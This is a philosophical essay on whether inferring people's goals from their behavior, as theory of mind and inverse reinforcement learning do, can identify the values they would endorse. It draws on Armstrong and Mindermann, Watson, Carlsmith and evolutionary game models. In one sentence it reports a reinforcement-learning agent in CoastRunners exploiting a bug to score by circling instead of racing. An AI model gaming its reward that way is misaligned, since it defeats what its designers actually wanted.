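# Predicting others' behavior versus identifying the values they would endorse

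## How people read one another's goals, and why AI designers want to copy it

Theory of mind is the capacity to explain and predict people's behavior by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to them. For example, someone who sees a neighbor leave the house, pat a coat pocket and turn back immediately infers that the neighbor wants the keys and believes they are still inside, though neither mental state can be observed directly. Psychologists have studied this capacity under this name since 1978, when Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have it.

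Natural selection probably helped to shape theory of mind, since it helps to know what a rival or partner is about to do. But predicting what people will do is different from knowing what they would endorse on reflection, and a mind may be good at the first without being good at the second. This difference matters in philosophy, and it now has practical importance for engineers who hope to give machines a human-like sense of what people want.

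### Working backward from action to desire

The leading formal account treats mind-reading as planning in reverse. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) starts with an observer who has a rough model of how beliefs and desires produce action. The observer expects other people to take efficient means to their ends, given what they believe. Baker follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in calling this expectation the principle of rationality. The observer can use the model to predict actions from desires, or invert it to infer which desires would have made the observed actions sensible. Psychologists call this inference inverse planning, and *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) still describes it as a standard model of theory of mind.

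Even young infants seem to have some ability to read others' goals. In a 1998 experiment that Baker recounts, Woodward showed infants of five and six months an arm that repeatedly grasped one of two objects, then swapped the objects' positions. The infants looked longer when the arm reached to the old place and grasped the other object, as if they had expected it to pursue the original one. Infants showed no such difference when an arm-shaped pole made the same movements.

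In symbols, the backward step is an application of Bayes's rule:

P(R, p | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | R, p) × P(R, p)

R is the reward function, which scores each thing the person might do or bring about by how much the person wants it. The planner, p, is whatever turns those wants into action, including the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. P stands for probability, and the upright bar means "given". The left side is how likely a particular combination of wants and planner is, given what the person did. The first term on the right, the likelihood, is the chance that someone with those wants and that planner would have behaved this way. The last term, the prior, is what the observer assumes about the person's goals and rationality before seeing the behavior. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right side for every combination and then rescales the results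 to add up to one.

Alan Jern's textbook chapter *Social cognition* works through an example in which two people choose fruit. Jules can have either a peach or a bundle of an apple, an orange and a banana, and takes the peach. Rue can have either a bundle of a peach, an apple and an orange or a single banana, and takes the bundle. Both end up with a peach, but Jules gave up more fruit to get it. Suppose that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its total utility. If both people value every fruit at one unit, the probability of the observed choice is 0.119 for Jules and 0.881 for Rue. If they value a peach at four units and the other fruits at one, the probabilities rise to 0.731 and 0.993. Rue's choice is likely either way, so it is only weak evidence of a preference for peaches. The observer's conclusion also depends on the prior. An observer who initially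 believes that one person in ten values peaches this highly, and that everyone else likes all fruit equally, should end up about 41 percent sure that Jules prefers peaches and 11 percent sure that Rue does.

Models of this family usually leave the planner very little freedom. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × Q), where Q is the estimated cost of reaching the goal after taking that action and β measures how reliably the person picks actions with a lower Q. A person with a large β plans almost perfectly, while one with a β close to zero acts almost at random. The model requires β to be greater than zero. If the sign were reversed in the fruit example, so that Jules tended to pick whatever he liked less, a Jules who liked all fruit equally would take the lone peach with probability 0.881. This Jules fits the choice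 better than the peach lover does, and only the prior assumption that β is positive rules him out.

Baker tested inverse-planning models by showing people animated figures moving through simple mazes and asking which of several marked objects each figure was heading for. The models closely matched people's answers. The experiments are good evidence about how people attribute goals. They were not designed to test whether those attributions are true, since the models were judged against the observers' answers and the animated figures had no values to identify.

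### The engineers' version of the problem

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to collect as much reward as it can, and somebody has to specify what earns reward, which is easy to get wrong. One program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners never finished the course because it found a bug that let it score higher by crashing round in circles. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell formulated in 2000, tries to avoid this problem by inferring the reward function from the behavior of someone who already does the task well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how engineers have used the method to guide self-driving vehicles in conditions missing from the demonstrations. A learned reward function can also let a machine outperform the person it watched, which plain imitation cannot do.

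Inferring others' goals resembles theory of mind so closely that *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) treats the two as equivalent. If people already infer what others want all day long, copying the abilities they use looks like an obvious shortcut for AI designers.

### Why behavior does not settle what a person wants

Some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows that the person plans well. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that an expert's behavior determines the reward function only up to a term that depends on the state the expert is in. Adding a bonus when the expert enters a state and subtracting it when the expert leaves, adjusted for the delay, does not change the best course of action. This ambiguity is fairly mild, and watching the expert in enough different environments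 can remove much of it.

The problem gets much worse once the observer allows for people's systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume the observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, which they call the person's policy, π. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if the planner outputs π when given that reward function. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because one possible planner outputs π whatever its input. All compatible pairs give the observed behavior the same likelihood, so further observation never changes their relative odds from those in the observer's prior.

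The paper's appendix illustrates this with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, and only an unlikely pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat it, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and is judging her chances from the cards. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win big, and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet calling makes sense under both. Watching a few more evenings of play might reveal which one she has, but, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, only to an observer who already makes many assumptions about people.

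The general result concerns whole policies. Anchoring bias, for example, occurs when an irrelevant number shifts a judgment. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods such as chocolate. At least four combinations of planner and reward function fit this behavior.

| Planner the observer assumes | Reward function that then fits | Conclusion about the buyer |
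|---|---|---|
| Roughly sensible, with human biases | Likes chocolate, likes keeping money | The digits distorted the price |
| Fully rational | One point for whatever the buyer in fact does, none for anything else | The buyer really prefers to pay more after seeing high digits |
| Fully anti-rational, always choosing the worst option | The same points with a minus sign | The buyer dislikes every choice and makes it anyway |
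| Indifferent, with the same output whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | The buyer wants nothing |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three combinations degenerate. All four predict exactly the same purchases but would lead a helpful machine to do very different things. The paper uses an earlier theorem to quantify the danger. Whatever the machine does, some reward function that it cannot rule out would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

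Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the same data, does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Given any compatible pair, a short program can apply the planner to the reward function to obtain the policy. Another short program can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs; for the fully rational one, it only has to award a point whenever an action matches the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

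Removing the degenerate pairs by hand would not be enough either. If we reverse every want in the sensible pair in the first row, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given, the behavior stays the same. In the shorter proof that Armstrong gives elsewhere, the two descriptions differ by two minus signs, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposites.

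The proof holds only for a "reasonable" programming language, because one could always invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest. The paper also argues that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because human biases are intricate and judgments of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. This is a conjecture with thin support, since human wants and biases could take many lines to write down without any shorter recipe producing the same behavior. The reversal of signs does not depend on the conjecture, so it is damaging even if the conjecture is wrong.

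Later researchers have mostly accepted the point and looked for extra information. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for example, proposes training on tasks where the rewards are already known. This is sensible engineering, but someone still has to specify the rewards for those tasks.

### Armstrong's way out

People nonetheless judge one another's wants and lapses constantly, and they often agree. Hardly anyone thinks that the chocolate buyer is deeply attached to social security numbers. Observation alone could not have taught them this, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share priors that go beyond simplicity. They call these priors normative assumptions because they are assumptions about how behavior reveals preferences, and observation alone cannot establish them.

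Armstrong then suggests using the shared priors directly. In *Humans interpreting humans* he lists some deliberately obvious truths. A person who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you. A drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. Almost everyone accepts such statements, including the people they describe. Armstrong explains this by saying that "natural selection is lazy", so people all use the same kind of mental machinery to assess one another, and each person tends to use the same machinery for assessing others as for self-assessment. He therefore proposes a normative assumption, β (unrelated to the β above), that if H and G are both human, G's model of H's preferences and rationality is informative about H's actual preferences and rationality.

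He acknowledges that the agreement varies between cultures, between people, and even within one person. Building the assumption into a machine also poses a practical problem. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) warns that in the worst case, theory of mind is so entangled with the rest of the brain that no principled method could extract it without already having it.

### Agreement, prediction and truth

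The assumption's value depends on what "informative" means. It could mean that observers agree with one another, that they predict behavior well, or that what they say about a person's values is true. Observers can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

Agreement about people's goals is the easiest evidence to establish and the weakest, because people who share a faulty method can agree on a wrong answer. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* gives the example of people who applied their machinery for understanding humans to the weather and concluded that there were gods. A whole village could have agreed that Thor was angry. Observers also often agree with the person they are observing, which seems stronger evidence because that person has a view from the inside. But if people assess themselves and others with the same machinery, as Armstrong supposes, that machinery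 explains the agreement, and self-report is not an independent check.

Success at predicting behavior is some evidence that people read one another's goals correctly. Someone who expects a drunk friend to miss the last train will often be right, and a theory of mind that got such things wrong would be of little use. But good predictions can only count against combinations of wants and planner (the process that turns wants into actions) that predict different behavior. They can't distinguish between combinations that predict the same behavior, and these can include both a person's actual wants and the opposite wants, each paired with a different planner. Armstrong separates predicting people from identifying what they want by the purpose of each. Dennett's intentional stance treats something as a rational agent in order to predict it, while Armstrong's "preference stance" works out what people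 want in order to satisfy them. He writes that a superintelligent machine could predict human behavior perfectly and still conclude that humans are fully rational, and "It would not be wrong." If empathy makes people easier to predict, that is because human brains already contain the machinery for it.

It is fair to ask what would make a claim about someone's values true. In *normative assumptions regret*, Armstrong holds that normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function, not a means of finding one that already existed. One of his readers, Veedrac, objected that a preference for a happy and meaningful life over a life of pure agony is a fact, and that anyone who denied it would be mistaken about the world. Veedrac has a point about agony, but for most of what people care about, the dispute changes less than it seems to. Armstrong still has to ask whether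 a given definition is a good one, and he relies on human judgment to answer. So both sides need some standard besides behavior, and an obvious candidate is what the person would approve of on reflection. By that standard, an observer could predict someone faultlessly for years and still be wrong about what they value.

Armstrong suggests that people's goals and their ways of predicting one another evolved together. A commenter on *Humans interpreting humans* sees people's ability to read goals as a hopeful sign for AI, but adds that what people take to be their goals may only be signals. Even if selection favored the human prior because it made good forecasts, it is an open question whether that is a reason to trust the prior about what other people value.

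## What it means for a person to endorse a value

Tomas, a hypothetical man, lives in a small band that is feuding with its neighbors. When his cousins call for a revenge raid, he joins them 19 times in 20. Two people who know him well explain this differently: reading A is that he values revenge, and reading B is that he values peace but gives in to pressure from his cousins. Both readings predict a 95 percent chance that he will join the next raid, so either is enough for someone who only needs to know whether he will join.

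The two people may also mean different things by "values". Someone who says that Tomas values revenge could mean any of five things.

| What the observer attributes | What would make the attribution true | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| An action-guiding preference for revenge | Ranking revenge high best predicts what Tomas chooses | His choices, especially in unusual situations |
| A stated preference for revenge | Tomas says he prefers it, or would if someone asked | His words, which may vary with the audience |
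| A desire for revenge that he wants to have | He wants this desire to be the one that moves him | Attempts to feed the desire or to hold it back |
| Something he would stand by after ordinary reflection | He would still defend revenge after thinking calmly and honestly with the knowledge he has | Calm conversation, regret, plans made in advance |
| An idealized value | He would value revenge under improved conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning | No direct trace; at most, changes of mind as he learns more |

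### What Tomas does and what he says

An action-guiding preference is the easiest of these to study, though ordinary raids reveal less about it than one might expect. Under the choice rule from the fruit example, a 95 percent chance of joining means that joining beats staying home by 2.94 units of utility, the natural logarithm of the 19-to-1 odds. On reading A, revenge could supply all 2.94 units. On reading B, Tomas's dislike of bloodshed might subtract 2 units while his cousins' pressure adds 4.94. Both readings give the same total, which is all an observer can learn from the raids alone.

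Now suppose an elder offers to mediate, and the cousins promise not to hold it against anyone who accepts. Under reading A, if Tomas sees compensation as no substitute for revenge, he still chooses the raid 95 percent of the time. Under reading B, he no longer feels the pressure and chooses it about 12 percent of the time. An observer could therefore learn more from Tomas's response to one offer of mediation than from watching him raid for years.

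Even so, Tomas's response to mediation mainly shows what motivates him, and he may not approve of that motive. A man who craved revenge but was ashamed of the craving might also turn the mediator down.

An observer could ask Tomas what he values, but he may tell his cousins that revenge is a duty and tell his wife that he is sick of it. Even a sincere answer can conflict with what he does. In *What is it like to be an addict*, Flanagan describes sincerely telling loved ones and mental health professionals that he wanted not to use drugs, and then using them again and again. Philosophers disagree about how far to trust such reports. According to Matthews and Kennett, Foddy and Savulescu regard addiction as a strong appetite for pleasure, and they doubt addicts' reports that emphasize its ill effects or deny that the drug still brings pleasure. An observer who reasoned the same way about Tomas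 would trust the 19 raids over his complaints. But neither his actions nor his words should automatically take priority, and the observer needs some idea of what valuing is to weigh them.

### Wanting to want something

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that what sets persons apart is the ability to want some of their own desires, and not others, to move them. He called such a want a second-order volition. Merely wanting to have a desire doesn't count. In one of his examples, a man curious about addiction would like to feel a craving for heroin but doesn't want the craving to make him take any. Frankfurt called someone with no second-order volitions a wanton.

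This explains reading B neatly. Tomas wants to please his cousins and also wants peace, and he wants the desire for peace to be the one he acts on. His behavior could hint at this, for example if he finds reasons to be away when tempers are high or asks a friend to talk him out of the next raid.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that second-order volitions are just more desires. Adding them to a conflict creates more competing desires without explaining why any of them should represent the person's own position. Tomas could be a wanton about his second-order volitions, not caring which of them wins. Frankfurt had anticipated this and replied that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no further question arises. Watson finds this reply arbitrary if it only means refusing to go up another level. He also argues that if decisive commitment is what matters, a person can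 commit directly to a course of action, and the levels add little. Frankfurt's emphasis later changed. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt's later articles focus on which of these higher-order elements a person identifies with wholeheartedly.

Watson's objection is strong. Tomas might wish to be free of his vengefulness only because his grandmother scolded him for fighting. That wish would still be a desire about a desire, but he might see nothing in it worth keeping.

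### Valuing and ordinary reflection

According to Watson, to value something is to think it good or worthwhile, and people can want things they don't value at all. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees nothing good in the injury, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh.

Watson accordingly distinguishes two systems in a person. The valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with the person's factual beliefs, produces judgments about what is best to do, all things considered. The motivational system is the set of considerations that moves the person to act. On reading A, Tomas's two systems are aligned on the raids. On reading B, they conflict, because he judges it best to stay home but goes anyway.

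Watson admits that the distinction is hard to draw in terms of behavior, because valuing something includes wanting it, and wanting it includes being disposed to try to get it. This also limits how far values and behavior can diverge. If Tomas never felt any inclination toward peace, even when peace was easy, that would count against the claim that he valued it. Reading B therefore needs support from somewhere in his life, and his response to the mediator is an obvious place to look.

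Watson identifies a person's values by the principles and aims the person would put forward "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as part of a good and defensible life. The timing matters because a strong desire can temporarily sway a person's judgment. On the night after an ambush, Tomas may sincerely believe that revenge is right. If he thought otherwise the week before and regrets the belief a week later, his view that night is poor evidence of what he values.

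What a person feels in a calm moment is not enough to show what he endorses, since habitual reactions can persist even then. Watson describes someone raised to think that divorce is always wrong, who still recoils from it despite seeing no justification for staying married. Tomas might likewise feel a dull guilt whenever he misses a raid, and call missing it wicked, without believing on reflection that he should have gone. An observer would need to ask him what reasons he sees for going, and hear his answer when his cousins were not listening.

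An endorsed value is something a person approves of being moved by when they reflect on it, and Watson's test is a reasonable way to make that idea usable. Other philosophers spell out the approval differently. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, contrast David Lewis, for whom valuing something requires a second-order desire for it, with Michael Smith, for whom it requires a belief that the thing is good. Both accounts make sense of a parent who wants to treat her child fairly and sometimes wants to scream at the child, but values only the fairness. (Ordinary people's use of the word "value" also depends on their own moral opinions.)

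Ordinary reflection won't always produce an answer. Watson concedes that it is something of a fiction to credit most people with a coherent plan of life, and that a person may face conflicts they cannot resolve. Tomas might care about both loyalty and mercy and not know what to think when they conflict. On many matters, though, he will have a view, and there is some fact about what he would say if a trusted friend asked him at a calm moment.

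### What he would value if he knew more

Honest reflection can go wrong when it starts from false beliefs. Suppose Tomas thinks the neighbors killed his brother, who in fact died in a fall. He may calmly and sincerely endorse taking revenge, yet most people would say he is mistaken by his own standards. Philosophers have used cases like this to argue that a person's real values, or what is good for them, depend on what they would want under better conditions.

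Philosophers have explained what it means to endorse a value in several ways. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, defines a value roughly as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He adds that this definition leaves open what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, reports that Lewis's ideal requires a completely accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. In 1986 Peter Railton instead considered what a better-informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. Railton also insisted that a person's good must not be "intolerably alienating", meaning it must connect with something in that person's own makeup.

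Smith (1989) analyzes the right thing for a person to do as what they would desire after deliberating in accordance with principles of reason. One candidate principle is that relieving someone's pain when you can is desirable, other things being equal. Smith compares this with the means-end principle, which implies that someone who believes an end is desirable and knows how to reach it, but sees nothing desirable in the means, is reasoning badly. If the principle about pain is also valid, someone who sees nothing desirable in relieving another's pain is reasoning badly in the same way.

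These accounts could imply different advice for Tomas. Picturing the raid vividly, including the grief of the dead man's children, might turn him against it. A well-informed adviser in Railton's sense could see all that and still want the actual Tomas to go, because he may not survive the winter if his cousins cast him out. On Smith's account, any rational creature would accept the same principles of reason, so Tomas's temperament and his cousins matter only as circumstances to which those principles apply.

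An observer can sometimes see how Tomas's desires change as he learns more. If he loses interest in the raid after someone tells him how his brother really died, that is evidence about what he would want with more information. But nobody will ever observe a fully informed Tomas, so any claim about what this idealized Tomas would want goes well beyond the evidence.

### Could anyone be fully informed?

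The nineteenth-century moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick set the demanding standard that a person should have a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what it would be like to get each thing they desire. A fully informed Tomas must therefore know how many people each raid would kill, and also how it would feel to live as a respected avenger and how it would feel to live as a peacemaker who never killed anyone.

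In separate papers published in 1994 and 1995, David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether one person could have such a forecast of every life open to them. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who tries out many possible first kisses to compare them soon can't experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone. In the same way, if Tomas had lived through the avenger's life, he couldn't then experience the peacemaker's life as someone with no memory of killing. Erasing his memory between lives would restore his innocence, but he would then be unable to compare them.

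If the objection succeeds, there is no such person as the fully informed Tomas, so there is no fact about what he would want. The objection is weaker against modest improvements in what Tomas knows, since he can learn how his brother died. In 2009, Sobel himself still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible accounts of well-being available, though he acknowledged serious criticisms he had not answered.

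### Why improve on actual desires at all?

David Enoch raised a different problem in 2005, which Sobel sets out in detail. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time, and a working watch is more likely to show it. If the correct time were simply whatever the watch showed, there would be no such reason to charge it. Theories of idealized value seem to be in that position, because they hold that the informed person's attitudes determine what is valuable rather than track an independent truth about it. Enoch therefore asks what reason such theorists have to prefer informed attitudes to the ones people already have. If the reason is that informed attitudes give more sensible answers, the theorists seem to be relying on some other standard for which answers are sensible.

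Sobel replies that better information gives a person a more accurate idea of what they are choosing between. A careful test of someone's favorite ice cream might have them cleanse their palate between flavors and vary the order of tasting. These steps are meant to help the taster respond to the flavors as they really are, and the test's designers need no opinion about which flavor should win. Similarly, a desire that rests on a false idea of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it is. On this account, the procedure tries to get the facts about the options right, and the person's desires still settle which option is better.

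This seems right about Tomas's brother, since Tomas wanted to punish a killer and there was no killer. It also explains why Tomas need not feel alienated from what his better-informed self would want, any more than a visitor feels alienated by asking a local where to eat. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But he had already conceded that his criticism does not apply to theorists who propose revising the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it, and Sobel points out that many prominent defenders of idealized value do this.

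Sobel's reply helps less when Tomas has the facts straight but is torn between loyalty and mercy, because accurate information about both options may leave him just as torn. Theories of idealized value are supposed to handle such conflicts too, but different procedures may give different answers in these cases.

### Which improved self counts?

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines what he calls idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would have certain favorable attitudes toward it after some process of idealization. Carlsmith has doubts about the view but describes it as something like his own best guess.

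He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its design. Engineers could make Clippy much smarter and then check that the slot still held the same goal. People have no such slot. Their desires, habits and principles are tangled together, and idealization is supposed to turn them into something that can play the role of Clippy's goal. Nobody can test idealization by checking that it preserved the person's values, because on this view the relevant values are whatever idealization produces.

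The order of a person's experiences might change which values they come to endorse. Tomas could spend a year among the widows of his own band and then a year among the neighbors' widows, or the reverse. He would learn the same facts either way, but one order might leave him committed to revenge and the other to peace. It can also be hard to say whether an experience has taught a person something or merely changed them. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the book may regard reading it as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it would see it as a revelation.

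So someone has to choose a procedure, and Carlsmith finds problems with each obvious way of choosing. Full information about the world would not tell Tomas how much weight to give loyalty, though requiring it looks neutral. Requiring him to be calm or empathetic might settle the matter, but it would build in a value judgment about which states of mind deserve trust. Letting Tomas choose the procedure himself respects his point of view. But he may be undecided about procedures too, and some people would choose a method that protected their present beliefs from all further evidence.

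Defining the right procedure as the one Tomas would choose if he were idealized is circular, because we must already know how to idealize him to find out what he would choose. A weaker test is whether he would approve of the procedure after going through it, but this test is too easy to pass. Anyone able to brainwash Tomas into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him approve of the brainwashing.

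### Whether there is anything to be right about

These objections affect what it could mean for natural selection to have made people good judges of one another's values. Calibration by selection means that people's attributions match the facts because ancestors whose attributions matched better left more descendants, so there must be facts to match. Suppose one procedure leads Tomas to revenge, another leads him to peace, and nothing makes either procedure the right one. Then there is no fact about whether his idealized values favor revenge or peace. An observer who says the idealized Tomas loves peace would be neither accurate nor inaccurate, and neither selection, learning nor careful observation could improve the attribution.

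One reply is that the procedures may converge. Carlsmith offers only the hope that the order in which people learn things makes little difference in the end, and that many different ways of idealizing Tomas lead to much the same place. Smith's theory would give a stronger reason to expect convergence, since all rational creatures would reason from the same principles, but Smith accepts that there may be no valid principles of this kind. If there are, an observer could work out much of what the idealized Tomas wants by studying reason and Tomas's circumstances, without examining his character.

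A more modest, commonsense reply is that complete agreement may be unnecessary. Carlsmith points out that some people are bald, although nobody can say exactly how much hair a person must lose to be bald. He thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so now. The same reasoning applies to Tomas. Nearly every plausible version of him who knew about the fall would give up the raid to avenge his brother, and an observer who says so is right. His better-informed selves may disagree about whether a family's honor is ever worth a life. If they do, there is no correct answer for an observer to give on that question. This reply is persuasive, but it supports only the attributions on which the plausible procedures agree, and there is still some room to argue about which procedures are plausible.

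A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested proceeding in small steps, each of which the person at the previous step would approve. Tomas might first let his temper cool, then find out how his brother died, then decide whom else he should listen to. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reasonable way to find a self worth deferring to. Small steps also stay close to something an observer could check. But the reader warned that even simple steps involve value judgments, because different ways of improving a person can shift the balance between their conflicting desires.

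Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and that what a hypothetical self would want does not bind them. If he is right, Tomas has not yet settled what he values on some questions. An observer might correctly predict his decision on such a question, but until he makes it, he has no value on that question for the observer to identify.

Ordinary reflection is a safer standard than idealization for judging whether people read one another's values accurately. It also has gaps, as Watson admits, but it does not require a being who has lived every possible life. If Tomas would tell a trusted friend, on a calm day and with nothing to gain, that he wishes the raids would stop, then someone who thinks he values revenge is wrong about him.

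## What natural selection rewards in a reader of minds

An observer who wrongly believes that Tomas values revenge may still know exactly when he will join a raid. Natural selection can correct this mistake only if it makes observers less likely to survive or leaves them with fewer offspring. Formal models of the evolution of mind reading are useful here because each needs explicit assumptions about what players learn about one another and how that knowledge benefits them.

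### Learning preferences in a changing world

Robalino and Robson (2016) argue in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* that evolution would favor learning others' preferences rather than relying on simple trial and error, because people keep meeting new situations.

Robalino and Robson illustrate the two ways of learning with vervet monkeys. A vervet on the losing side of a fight sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and all the monkeys scatter. The caller may understand that the others fear leopards and exploit their fear. Or it may have made the call by accident once while losing, found that it helped, and repeated it ever since.

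In the model, randomly matched players repeatedly play a game with a fixed structure. They move in a set order, have the same number of options at each move, and see every earlier move. Only the outcomes at the end of the game change, and these are drawn at random each round from a stock that grows by one outcome per period. Players know their own payoff from every outcome but nobody else's, and they can see what others chose in earlier rounds.

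Naive players treat every new combination of outcomes as a separate problem. The first time they face one, they can base their choice only on their own payoffs, though they can be as clever as one likes when they face it again. Sophisticated players observe which outcomes later movers choose over others and use those choices to work out a preference ranking for each role. One sophisticated strategy is to always play the best reply to those rankings once they are known. After each round, the strategy that earned the most becomes more common.

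The result depends on how fast new outcomes arrive. If the stock holds m outcomes, players get about m^α rounds before the next one appears, so a larger α means slower change. Let A be the number of options at each move. Robalino and Robson prove that if

1 < α < A² − 1,

then the share of players who learn others' rankings and reply optimally approaches 100 percent in every role that has a later mover to anticipate. With two options per move, α must lie between 1 and 3.

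These limits come from comparing the number of rounds played with how much each kind of player has to learn. With two players, two options each, α = 2 and a stock of 100 outcomes, the first mover could face 100 million arrangements of four outcomes. At most a million rounds have been played by then, so a naive player recognizes at most 1 percent of the arrangements. The hundredth outcome adds only 99 new pairs for the second mover to rank, and about 10,000 rounds follow before the next outcome arrives. As the stock grows, almost every game is new to the naive players, while the sophisticated players know nearly all the rankings they need. If α is below 1, new outcomes arrive too fast for either kind of player to learn. If α is above the upper limit, some naive players have already seen most of the situations they face and may do as well as the sophisticated players.

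Sophisticated players keep their advantage even if their extra brainpower reduces their payoff by a small fixed amount in every game. This differs from a 1993 model by Dale Stahl, in which smarter players could not drive out simpler ones who happened to have the right strategy. In Robalino and Robson's model, such luck cannot last because any fixed rule for unfamiliar games keeps producing wrong choices in some of them.

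### Why a learned ranking carries over

Suppose Ada chooses one of two baskets and Ben then picks an item from it, which they share. The first basket holds honey, worth 10 to Ada, and palm wine, worth 1. The second holds fish, worth 6, and nuts, worth 4. Ada has never seen these four items together. The first basket is slightly better for her on average (5.5 against 5). But if Ben prefers wine to honey, she gets 1 from the first basket, while the second would give her at least 4. Her best choice depends entirely on how Ben ranks honey and wine.

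A naive Ada has to guess, but a sophisticated one remembers that Ben once took wine over honey when the other basket held eggs and figs. Although that was a different game, Ben faced the same choice in it, so she takes the fish and nuts.

She could manage with even less experience if she assumed that Ben's preferences were consistent. If she had seen him take wine over fish one day and fish over honey another, she could work out that he would take wine over honey. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2017) calculate in *Applying "Theory of Mind"* that, with N possible outcomes, the number of example games a learner needs grows in proportion to N⁴ for a naive player, N² for one who remembers Ben's choices between pairs, and N for one who also reasons from consistency.

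To test whether people learn this way, they had 174 students play 90 rounds, half in Ada's role and half in Ben's. The rounds were built from seven outcomes, which allow 105 strategically different games but only 21 pairs of outcomes. First movers learned the second movers' preferences better than trial and error could explain, and those who reported fewer autism-spectrum behaviors learned better. The effect was moderate. First movers also relied on their own partners' past choices and seemed to ignore those of everyone else in the room, which they could see on their screens.

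### What the sophisticated players have learned

Ada has learned an ordinal ranking in which Ben takes wine over honey. She doesn't know how strongly he prefers wine or whether he approves of the preference. Suppose Ben is trying to give up drink and regrets every cup. Ada will choose the second basket whether she thinks he values wine or knows he wishes he could leave it alone. Either way, she eats the same food and, in the model, leaves the same number of descendants.

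The model cannot represent Ben's regret, because it identifies his preferences with his material payoffs. The experiment did much the same by paying second movers a set amount for each outcome. Even if we added a label to each ranking to show whether its owner endorses it, nobody's payoff would depend on the label. A player who tracked it would therefore do no better than one who ignored it, and would do worse if tracking took any effort.

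Even inferring Ben's preference from his choice requires assuming that everyone in the model takes a dominant action when one is available, meaning an action whose every possible outcome is better for that player than every possible outcome of the alternatives. Ben moves last, so he takes the item with the higher payoff to him. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the modelers have fixed the planner in advance, which lets Ada infer a ranking from a choice. An Ada who had both Ben's planner and his ranking backward would do equally well. Robalino and Robson write that it is unimportant what the sophisticated players think, or whether they think at all, as long as they act as if they had learned the rankings.

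They defend the assumption about dominant actions by pointing to the large population, where players meet at random. One person's choice doesn't affect what later opponents expect, so nobody gains by hiding a preference. In a band as small as Tomas's, a man might gain by hiding one, so the model probably makes other people easier to read than they were for our ancestors. It also leaves out partner choice and persuasion, where other people's endorsed values could have mattered more.

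### How much reasoning about reasoning?

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, found that selection need not favor ever deeper mind reading, even for prediction. Their simulated players differ in how many layers of "I think that you think" they can handle. A level-0 player only tracks how often an opponent makes each choice. A level-1 player treats the opponent as a level-0 learner and works out what that learner currently expects. Players at higher levels assume that the opponent is at some level below their own and try to work out which.

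Devaine and colleagues ran every pairing of levels 0 to 4 through 512 rounds of two games. In hide-and-seek, one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. In the battle of the sexes, both players gain by making the same choice, but each prefers a different one. The researchers then simulated evolution, with types that had higher average earnings becoming more common.

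When all encounters were competitive, level 4, the highest level allowed, took over the population. When all were cooperative, the population settled at about one-third level 1 and two-thirds level 2. Mixtures of the two games usually led to a similar blend of levels 1 and 2 once cooperation was common enough, and longer games lowered that threshold. Level 0 died out except when players met for a single round. The simulation imposed no penalty for deeper reasoning, so such a penalty cannot explain why deeper reasoners failed to take over when cooperation was common.

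Cooperation has this effect partly because being read by a smarter partner does no harm when both people want to coordinate. Two level-2 players can even succeed because each wrongly assumes that the other is less sophisticated. Typically one comes to treat the partner as level 0 and the other treats the partner as level 1, and this difference lets them settle on the same choice. Each then predicts the other's behavior correctly while being wrong about how the other reasons.

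We can learn little from the model about reading values, because it leaves out social preferences such as fairness. It does show that accurate prediction and accurate attribution don't always occur together, even in a simple setting where we know both players' mental states exactly.

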